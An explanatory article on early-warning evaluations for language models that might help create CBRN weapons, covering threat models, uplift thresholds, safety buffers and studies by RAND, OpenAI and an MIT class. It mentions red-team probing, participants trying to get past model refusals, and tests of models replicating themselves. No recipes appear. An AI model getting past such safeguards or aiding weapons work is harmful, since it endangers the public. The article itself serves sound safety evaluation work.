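# Early-warning systems for language models that could assist with weapons creation

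## What an early-warning system consists of

An early-warning system is a set of tests, thresholds and agreed responses that should show, before harm occurs, that a language model could materially help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to requests. Knowledge of biology that helps a medical student could also help an attacker, and developers often find out what a new model can do only when they test it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the phrase in the title of *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the company's tests for dangerous abilities "early warning evaluations". Most of the published evidence concerns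 biology.

Public-health agencies use "early warning" to mean the detection of disease outbreaks. In the networks that the World Health Organization describes for humanitarian emergencies, each epidemic disease has an alert threshold, and staff investigate quickly whenever reports pass it. The non-profit SecureBio uses the term in *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* for a project that looks for genetic traces of pathogens in the wastewater of several cities. People who monitor outbreaks and people who test language models both have to decide which signal should trigger which response, a question that the Center for Health Security (2026) raises about wastewater data. However, an outbreak network looks for a pathogen that is already spreading, while testers of language models examine a tool that perhaps nobody has misused yet.

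The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) wrote its general definition of an early-warning system with storms and floods in mind. *Early warning system* lists the components as knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to act on it, and cautions that the whole system could fail if one of them does. For language models, an early-warning system has five similar parts: a threat model, an indicator, a threshold, a testing schedule, and a response that the developer has chosen beforehand.

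### The five parts

A threat model describes who might do harm, to what end and with what help. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, points out that testers need one before they can call any ability dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared six companies' safety policies in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found slight variations on one threat model. In it, a person or group with limited scientific training uses an AI model to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, and the AI model makes a significant difference compared with other available resources.

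The indicator is a proxy for the danger. Testers cannot let people build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they measure something close to that. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three main methods. A benchmark gives the model alone a fixed set of questions or tasks. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and probe the model interactively. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who do not. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on each new model, but OpenAI chose human participants for its 100-person study in 2024 because people correct a model's mistakes, reword requests and follow up, so they often get better information from it than a fixed script would.

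A threshold determines which test results require action. Most developers use a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compares this with the alternatives. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. A threshold could instead use the probability and severity of harm, which matter most, but nobody can estimate them reliably. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to test design, recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test and not debate it once testing is under way. Otherwise, a developer could look at the score and then choose a threshold that the model has not reached.

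The testing schedule determines how long a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers first test weaker models, which might give "early warning signs", and then test the new model at regular intervals during training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drafted a sample policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, under which a developer repeats the full evaluation every six months, and also for any model with at least four times the effective training compute of the last one it evaluated. The six-month rule is there because developers keep finding ways to improve a model after its main training. Google tests each new frontier model before its first external release and tests later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement.

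The last part of the system is the response. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer could study why the ability emerged, change the training methods, train a smaller model, delay a training run or pause one already under way. A tripwire, as OpenAI uses the word, calls for a milder response of caution and further testing. At Google, an alarm leads to a closer look at the model and then to a response plan, which usually means safeguards. If the model turns out to be still far from the danger level, the plan may instead be to move the alarm threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was badly placed, though outsiders then have to trust the company's explanation for the change. Without a plan, SecureBio expects a reactive, improvised response if a model crosses into dangerous biological ability, because risk is harder to observe in biology than in computer security. It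 made this prediction in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, written after the public had lost and regained access to Fable, an Anthropic model.

### Uplift and the baseline

A model that correctly answers a dangerous question has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous, because the answer may be in a textbook. Testers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a set of comparison resources alone, called the baseline. The baseline matters in practice. OpenAI reported that hazardous material was easier to find on the open internet than its researchers had expected.

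Suppose a tester randomly splits forty volunteers into two groups of twenty, gives everyone the same harmless planning exercise, and marks their answers from 0 to 10. One group uses the internet without a language model and averages 4.0. The other group also has the model and averages 5.5, so the uplift is 1.5 points. The tester could not have measured the uplift from the second group alone, because those volunteers might have averaged 5.5 without the model. Now suppose this model becomes free to everyone, and two years later a similar group averages 6.5 with a new model.

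| Resources | Average score | Uplift over the internet without a language model | Uplift over what was freely available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.0 | – | – |
| First model | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Later model | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column makes the later model look safer than the earlier one, although its users are more capable than any previous group. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and cites it as the reason to fix the baseline at the resources available in a particular year. But over time, a fixed baseline becomes less like the options a real attacker has. Developers have not settled which baseline to use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines its thresholds relative to "existing tools", while Google's current framework specifies a baseline without generative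 AI.

There is no agreed threshold for how much uplift is too much. The policies that the Forum compared refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, which leaves the decision to the developer's judgement.

### Who gets help, and with what

A model could widen access to existing threats or help create new ones. OpenAI tested for wider access first, reasoning that language models are best at putting together existing written knowledge. The think tank RAND (2026) adds a third possibility, that a model could help people get around controls on biological materials.

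The distinction matters because it usually corresponds to a difference in the user's expertise. The worry is that a novice could create a known threat that was formerly out of reach, while a trained biologist could create a novel one, which could be worse than anything in the existing record. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement among developers only on the need to measure help to low-skilled people, though several companies have further thresholds for experts. A test that suits one group can be useless for the other, because an introductory explanation may transform a beginner's work but add nothing to a virologist's.

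One argument for worrying more about novices is that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, concludes from this that easily available expertise would arm people who have the motive and lack only the skill. The same figures could also mean that motive is scarcer than skill, so extra skill would change little. Tests of models cannot settle which reading is right, because they measure how much a model helps, not how many people want that help.

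Novel threats also involve other software. Biological design tools predict protein structures or propose new genetic sequences, and users currently need training to operate them. Language models that act as agents, carrying out many steps and calling other programs on their own, may remove that need. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent combined with a design tool may have abilities that are not apparent when testers examine either one alone.

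Testers also distinguish what a model can do from what it will do for the public. Google first assesses "inherent risk", the risk before any safeguards, and then "residual risk", the risk that remains once the company has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up monitoring and secured its files against theft. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers run many biosafety tests before safeguards are in place, except for tests of the safeguards themselves. Otherwise, a model's refusals could hide dangerous knowledge that an attacker could still reach by getting past them. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses them or that the model itself misbehaves.

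Residual risk depends partly on what competitors do. Google's assessment takes into account whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because if they do, releasing another model adds little danger. This is a sound way to estimate marginal risk. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could point to the others' models, and nobody would be responsible for the total risk.

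### The stages from planning to release

Evaluators divide the making of a biological threat into stages to see where a model helps. OpenAI used five: ideation (planning), acquisition (obtaining materials and equipment), magnification (producing the agent in quantity), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. The Frontier Model Forum's list has six, with a separate stage for design and a final one, "amplify", for increasing the effects of an attack afterwards.

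Ideation depends mostly on information, which a language model can supply. Acquisition depends on money, materials and legal controls. Magnification and formulation require a wet lab, where people handle physical materials, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions convey poorly. Good troubleshooting advice may make up for some missing skill, but a written exam cannot show how much. OpenAI concluded that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat and that access to a wet lab, or expertise in fields such as microbiology, is the more likely bottleneck.

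Release takes both planning and practical skill. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most tests focus on. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway suggests that this gap matters. The cult made a nerve agent and killed 14 people with it, and the researcher David Manheim attributes the limited toll to the cult's failure to work out how and where to release the agent.

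An attacker has to complete every stage, so a large improvement at one may not help if the attacker still can't complete another. Some researchers therefore estimate the chance of success at each stage and multiply these estimates. A threshold based on a single stage can trigger a warning too early if another stage still blocks the attacker, or too late if the measured stage was never the obstacle.

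### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a warning about a model that could not give material help. It can delay a developer's release and deprive legitimate biologists of a useful tool. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a related objection that capability thresholds can be overly restrictive when they ignore likelihood, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. A missed alarm is a failure to warn about a model that could give material help, and it could lead to mass casualties. OpenAI judged missed alarms to be potentially much more harmful than false alarms, and observed that many standard statistical methods aim chiefly to prevent false alarms.

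Suppose individual scores in each group of the invented trial have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The uplift of 1.5 points then has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 3.1. By the usual convention this result is not statistically significant, but it does not show that the model gave no help, because the data fit an uplift of three points as well as they fit none. A tester worried about missed alarms would look at the upper end of the interval and either run a larger trial or take precautions in the meantime.

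Weak elicitation also causes missed alarms. If testers put less effort than an attacker would into eliciting, or drawing out, a model's full ability, they will underestimate the danger. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, identifies the burden of evidence as another cause. A developer needs evidence close to a complete path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a high threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not. The post proposes intermediate levels, each with a measurable trigger that the developer fixes in advance.

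METR's sample policy instead requires the developer to rule the ability out. To do so, the developer must find tasks that any dangerous model could do and show that its own model fails them even after a serious effort to make it succeed. Such a failure is strong evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, since a model may manage the easier task and still be of no use to an attacker. The method therefore accepts false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers.

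### Why the warning has to come first

Safeguards take time to build, and developers test models only at intervals, so a warning that triggers only at the dangerous level of capability will come too late. Google therefore defines lower alert thresholds, which should flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level (its name for a capability threshold) before the next full assessment. The gap between an alert threshold and its Critical Capability Level is the safety buffer.

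Simple arithmetic gives its size. Let danger begin at a score of *c*, let scores rise by *r* points a month, and let *t* be the months between tests and *p* the months that safeguards take to prepare. A model that scores just under the alert mark *a* goes unflagged until the next test, and keeps improving while the developer prepares. To be safe, the alert mark must satisfy

*a* ≤ *c* − *r*(*t* + *p*).

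If danger begins at a score of 80, scores rise 5 points a month, tests run every six months and preparation takes two months, the alarm must be set at 40 or lower. Testing every two months would allow it to be set at 60. Real progress is less regular and real scores are only proxies, so a prudent developer would set the alarm lower. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is using up the buffer.

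Forecasting can gain more time. Under METR's sample policy, before a developer trains a larger model, it must argue in writing that the model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. If the forecast is wrong, the developer can still stop. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might reach a threshold before safeguards were ready, and listed pausing further deployment or development as one response. A pause does not contain an open-weight model that is already public, because anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

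## 2023: the first tests and the first developer frameworks

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed that developers routinely test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to go ahead with training and release. Developers were already checking models for a few such abilities. OpenAI and outside experts had tested whether GPT-4, then its newest model, could buy certain chemical compounds. ARC Evals, a team that later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread copies of themselves.

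"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could cause, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Capability evaluations matter most when the worry is that a person will misuse the model. The paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities includes "weapons acquisition", which covers giving workable instructions for assembling a biological weapon. It defined "extreme" risks as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

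Developers get early warning from weaker models by looking at how their scores change with scale and predicting how the planned model will do. The tests need a wide range of difficulty, because if every current model fails a test completely, developers can't use the scores to estimate how close the next model is to passing.

Shevlane and colleagues also gave reasons why the forecast could fail. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so testing weaker models would not reveal them. Others go unnoticed in models that already have them. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. The tests carry risks too. Someone could use a set of dangerous questions to train a more dangerous model, and if published questions end up in training data, later scores mean little. The proposal therefore recommends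 keeping some tests private.

### A classroom exercise without a control group

A month later, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced early evidence about biology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in which three groups of three or four people without technical backgrounds in the life sciences spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models. The groups obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, references to published laboratory methods, and general advice on acquiring materials and outside help. Most of the answers came without a refusal.

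Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified some. The exercise cannot support so strong a claim, because no group worked without chatbots and so uplift could not be measured. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and the laboratory methods were already in the scientific literature. In the same hour, a control group with only a search engine might have found almost nothing or nearly as much as the students did.

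The researchers acknowledged most of this. They called their work a qualitative classroom exercise, without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records, and noted that the students had already heard experts discuss biological risk. They accepted that the chatbots could not yet enable a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, which they attributed mainly to how little is publicly known about which viruses would cause one. The chatbots also left out an essential requirement for one of the four pathogens, and a beginner might well not have noticed the omission.

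The exercise did establish that the chatbots of mid-2023 would discuss the subject at length with people who had no training in it. This worried Soice and colleagues enough that they recommended having independent specialists test every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also suggested removing the most dangerous publications from training data. Their preliminary estimate was that leaving out under 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a biomedical research database, would eliminate nearly all the risk.

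### RAND's comparison of planning teams

Unlike the classroom exercise, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that had a language model with teams that did not. The teams were made up of researchers playing the part of attackers. In preliminary findings in 2023, Mouton and colleagues had reported that models could produce concerning text, but had left its practical effect to later research.

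The full study came out in January 2024 and used models available in summer 2023. Its 45 participants formed 15 teams of three, and 12 of those teams made up the main comparison. The study used four invented scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had model A, and one had the internet and model B. RAND assigned the teams at random. Each team had to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well, so the participants were not novices.

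Eight judges scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four had expertise in biology and rated biological feasibility, while four security specialists rated operational feasibility. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores, and then scored again. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its two ratings (the square root of their product). A plan rated 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan rated 3 and 3 gets 3.0, although both have an ordinary average of 3. The uneven plan should score lower because an attack fails if either half of the plan does.

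| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, so the measured uplift was −0.22 points. The p-value was 0.64, which means if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such studies. Neither model made a significant difference by itself (p = 0.87 for A and 0.25 for B).

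A study with twelve teams could easily miss a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, or 360 people. The second estimate looks optimistic because the smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Ten times as many teams would reduce it only to about 0.3 points.

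The scores in the table also give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The study is therefore decent evidence against an average improvement of much more than 0.8 points, but it cannot distinguish a half-point improvement from none. If the models had truly added a full point, the result would have reached significance only about half the time. But even an extra 0.8 points would have raised the average internet-only plan to only about 4.3, below the judges' "satisfactory" range, which began at 7 and which no plan in the study reached.

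Team make-up seems to have mattered more than access to a model. RAND gave scenario 3 to three additional teams, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest in the study. That score is not fully comparable with the others because only four judges rated the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to diligent reading of published research, not to the model. Such large differences between teams would make an effect of a few tenths of a point very hard to detect.

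The models' safeguards complicate the result further. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams went back to searching the internet. Model B was more forthcoming, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One Model B team reported that it got the information it needed, yet it produced the lowest-scoring of the 12 plans, so users' own impressions are a poor guide to uplift. RAND tested only models with safeguards, and none that had been retrained for the purpose, so the study is better evidence of residual risk than of inherent risk.

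Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the language models of summer 2023. Their data better support their more cautious statement that they found no substantial advantage over the internet and could not disprove the existence of a risk. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly warned against treating this study and another recent experiment as conclusive. The study covered only planning, so it offers no evidence about help in a wet lab. RAND kept the identity of both models secret, so outsiders cannot use the study as a reference point for later versions of either one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that RAND tested GPT-4.

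### Anthropic's if-then commitments

RAND had not decided beforehand how large a difference in viability would be dangerous. The first developer frameworks tried to set thresholds in advance with if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. Anthropic credits ARC Evals with originating this approach, under the name "responsible scaling policy".

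Anthropic (2023) put its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but whose information was either no better than a search engine's or too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths that would not have occurred without the model. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, but saw a real risk that the next generation could qualify for ASL-3.

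Two details made the condition stricter. The baseline included search engines, textbooks and similar resources but explicitly excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 per cent of what its training cost could give it the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore did not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo that training within the same budget.

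Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's files well enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal them, and states could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic released the model, leading experts had to try to get significant help from it towards causing a catastrophe, with its safeguards on, and fail. If Anthropic could not meet these conditions in time, it had to pause training or delay release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

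The policy also set out what would happen after an alarm:

- If the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and carry on training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate whether the test had triggered too early. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
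- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its files and consider deleting them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review its existing uses.

The policy described this response in far more detail than the test meant to trigger it. It set a threshold for autonomous replication, a 50 per cent success rate on listed tasks, but gave no such figure for biological weapons because Anthropic was still working out threat models and tests with outside experts. The company also reserved the right to loosen its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic began issuing revised versions of the policy in October 2024, according to the changelog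 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### OpenAI's four risk levels

OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. Each had four risk levels, and OpenAI would assess every model before and after adding safeguards. The definitions below are for CBRN threats, and the rules apply to the risk level after safeguards.

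| Level | What the model makes possible | Could OpenAI release it? | Could OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Meaningfully better help for existing experts to create a known threat | Yes | Yes |
| High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in the field can create a CBRN threat | No | Yes |
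| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all can create a known one, or the model can do the whole job with connected equipment and no human help | No | No, except to make it safer |

OpenAI could still release a model to the public if it was "high" before safeguards and safeguards lowered it to "medium". OpenAI gave restricting access to trusted users as one possible way to lower the level. Security requirements depended on the level before safeguards, and OpenAI had to harden its defences against theft by the time a model reached "high". Since April 2025, OpenAI has instead used High and Critical as names for two capability thresholds.

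OpenAI planned to measure a model's risk level before safeguards by testing the "worst known case", including versions it had specially trained for the misuse in question. A dedicated team would run the tests, forecast changes in risk and report every month to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group could only make recommendations to the company's leadership, which made the decisions, and the board of directors could reverse them.

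OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *OpenAI preparedness framework* that the company was "adopting" a framework whose tests were only illustrative and whose scorecard of results did not yet exist. The criticism was fair at the time, since "meaningfully improved assistance" does not specify a score that testers could compare results with. OpenAI later published findings alongside its major models, including GPT-4o and o1, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

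### How much time a safety buffer gives

Both companies tied their testing schedules to effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Both better methods and more hardware raise it. OpenAI committed to testing whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

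Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so its tests should trigger when a model has about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval because a model's effective compute can keep growing between tests.

The time that a buffer provides depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it multiplies by *g* every year, it will have grown by a factor of *g*<sup>*L*</sup> after *L* years. A buffer of size *b* runs out when *g*<sup>*L*</sup> = *b*, so the lead time in years is

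*L* = log(*b*) / log(*g*).

If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, a fourfold buffer would last log(4)/log(15) ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months. The table shows the lead time in months for other growth rates. All of these rates are purely illustrative.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Twofold (OpenAI's testing interval) | Fourfold (Anthropic's testing interval) | Sixfold (Anthropic's buffer) |
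|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 15× | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30× | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

Because of the logarithms, the lead time falls slowly as the growth rate rises. With a fourfold buffer, doubling the rate from fifteenfold to thirtyfold shortens the lead time by only about five weeks. For the same reason, a developer who wants to double the lead time has to square the buffer, from fourfold to sixteenfold, and so accept alarms for much weaker models.

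A developer cannot count on the whole buffer. If a model narrowly avoids triggering the alarm and then grows fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 of Anthropic's sixfold buffer remains. At fifteenfold growth a year, that would last less than two months. Testing every three months would extend this to about five months if growth were steady. But a large training run might pass a fourfold increase in a few weeks, which is why Anthropic's policy called for tests during training.

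When growth is multiplicative, the previous section's rule for alert thresholds becomes *b* ≥ *g*<sup>*t* + *p*</sup>, where *b* is the buffer, *g* is the yearly growth factor, *t* is the time between tests and *p* is the time needed to prepare safeguards, with both times now in years. With tests every three months, six months of preparation and fifteenfold yearly growth, the buffer would have to be about 7.6, so a sixfold buffer would be slightly too small. With fourfold yearly growth, a buffer of about 2.8 would be enough.

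Anthropic would respond to a shortfall by pausing growth while it caught up. OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer and relied more on forecasts. It would limit release as soon as it expected a model to reach "high", because measures such as stronger security need "adequate lead time".

These calculations assume that developers know how much effective compute makes a model dangerous, but in 2023 they had little evidence about this for biological weapons. A buffer thought to be sixfold could turn out to be twofold, or might have no meaningful size if the dangerous ability emerges suddenly, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned. New ways of using an existing model can also shrink the buffer without further training. A prompting method as effective as a threefold increase in compute would immediately reduce a sixfold buffer to twofold, leaving about three months at fifteenfold annual growth.

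## January 2024: OpenAI's 100-person tripwire study

On 31 January 2024, six weeks after releasing its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published the study that gave early-warning systems for language models their name. The researchers wanted a tripwire that would show, with reasonable confidence, whether a model gives people better access to information about biological threats than the internet does. They tested GPT-4 with 100 people, more than twice as many as in the RAND study published the same month. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity specialists, wrote the tasks, trained the participants and graded the answers.

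### Participants, models and tasks

Fifty of the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience. The other fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly split each cohort into two groups of 25. One group had only the internet, and the other had the internet and GPT-4.

Students used the standard GPT-4, which refuses many dangerous requests, while experts used a research-only version that answered such requests directly. The researchers gave experts this version because they wanted to measure the model's full ability rather than the strength of its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or use data-analysis tools, so even the experts' version may have been less useful than GPT-4 with those tools.

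Members of the internet-only groups could be disqualified for using any generative AI, including the chatbots built into search engines. A proctor watched the experts' screens to enforce this rule. Members of the model groups learned how to prompt a language model and what mistakes to expect from it, then chose when to use it.

Everyone had up to five hours to complete five research tasks in random order, one for each of OpenAI's five stages from ideation to release. The median expert finished in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16, and only two people ran out of time.

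OpenAI used five measures. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether the participant had found a new approach). The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty.

An expert with a PhD in virology and over a decade of experience assessing scientific threats graded each answer against a detailed rubric. A second expert confirmed the score, and an automated grader checked it again. The human graders were not told which participants had used GPT-4, although they may have been able to guess from the length and style of some answers.

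A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps in that part of the task, since in practice the early failure would have stopped the work. As Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right. This is a sensible way to score an attacker's chances, but it doesn't show how close a participant came to succeeding. It probably also makes individual scores more variable, and so makes an average improvement harder to detect.

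### Protecting participants and information

The study could have taught people something dangerous, so Gryphon Scientific based each task on a different process and a different biological agent. That way, nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. But it also meant that each stage was tested with only one agent. If the model helped more with formulation than with release, for example, the difference could be due to the stage or the agent.

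All participants were US citizens or permanent residents. They had passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and received training in handling information with both peaceful and harmful uses. The experts worked under supervision at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones. OpenAI encrypted the connection to its models, kept the servers behind a firewall and switched off access when the experiment ended. It did not publish the full list of tasks or the grading rubric.

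Security also limited the size of the study. Each trial exposes a new group of people to hazardous information, and OpenAI expected other developers to run similar ones, so it used as few participants as it thought the science allowed. Wages were probably a smaller obstacle. Walsh reports that the experts earned $100 an hour, so paying another fifty for five-hour sessions would have cost at most $25,000.

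### What the scores showed

The table gives the difference between the people with GPT-4 and those with only the internet.

| Measure | Experts, with research-only GPT-4 | Students, with standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (out of 10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Time taken | No clear effect | No clear effect |
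| Self-rated difficulty | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Scores for innovation were low in every group, perhaps because participants saw no need to invent anything when well-known methods would do. OpenAI doubted whether the gain in completeness was entirely real, because language models write long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down.

The study cannot show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the experts also had a version that was less likely to refuse. Some students spent much of their time trying to get around the standard model's safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and about 1 per cent of the experts'. The students, whose median age was 25, were also better educated and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, so they were not typical beginners.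 In magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

OpenAI's next trial dealt with part of this problem. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes randomly assigning both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o. Because both groups were split across all three conditions, testers can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

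The averages may understate how much the model helped those who used it, because some people in the model groups never did. If one in five experts ignored it and got no benefit, an average gain of 0.88 points would mean an average gain of 1.1 among the rest. The lower figure is still the right one for predicting what happens when a model becomes available, since real attackers may ignore it too, but the higher figure is more relevant to an attacker determined to use it.

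### The 8-out-of-10 mark

The average accuracy score can rise without anyone coming close to a workable answer. Only a 10 meant that a participant had fully completed a task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores near 10 were also worrying, so it set 8 as its threshold for concern and counted how many participants reached it on each task.

More people reached the mark with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant under Barnard's exact test, which is suited to small numbers of successes and failures. Results were similar with a mark of 7. The researchers learned little from marks of 9 and 10 because hardly anyone scored that high except in ideation. When they counted the tasks each expert completed at or above the mark, the effect was moderately large but still not significant.

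The formulation task shows how little such counts can establish. One of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached the mark, compared with four of the 25 who had it. Fisher's exact test, which is slightly more conservative than Barnard's, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17. The GPT-4 group would have needed six successes, against one in the internet-only group, to bring the p-value below 0.05. A fourfold increase in success could be very important, but a difference of three people could also be due to chance.

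### The significance tests and the footnote

For the average scores, OpenAI ran a separate t-test for each measure, task and cohort. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the differences that chance typically produces. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only whether the model helped people, not whether it made them do worse. This makes real help easier to detect than it would be with a test for both.

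Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts would give 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent. The Bonferroni correction counters this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 would need a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. OpenAI did not state the number it divided by, so 50 is illustrative.

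After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant. A second set of tests, which compared ranks instead of average scores, gave the same result. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

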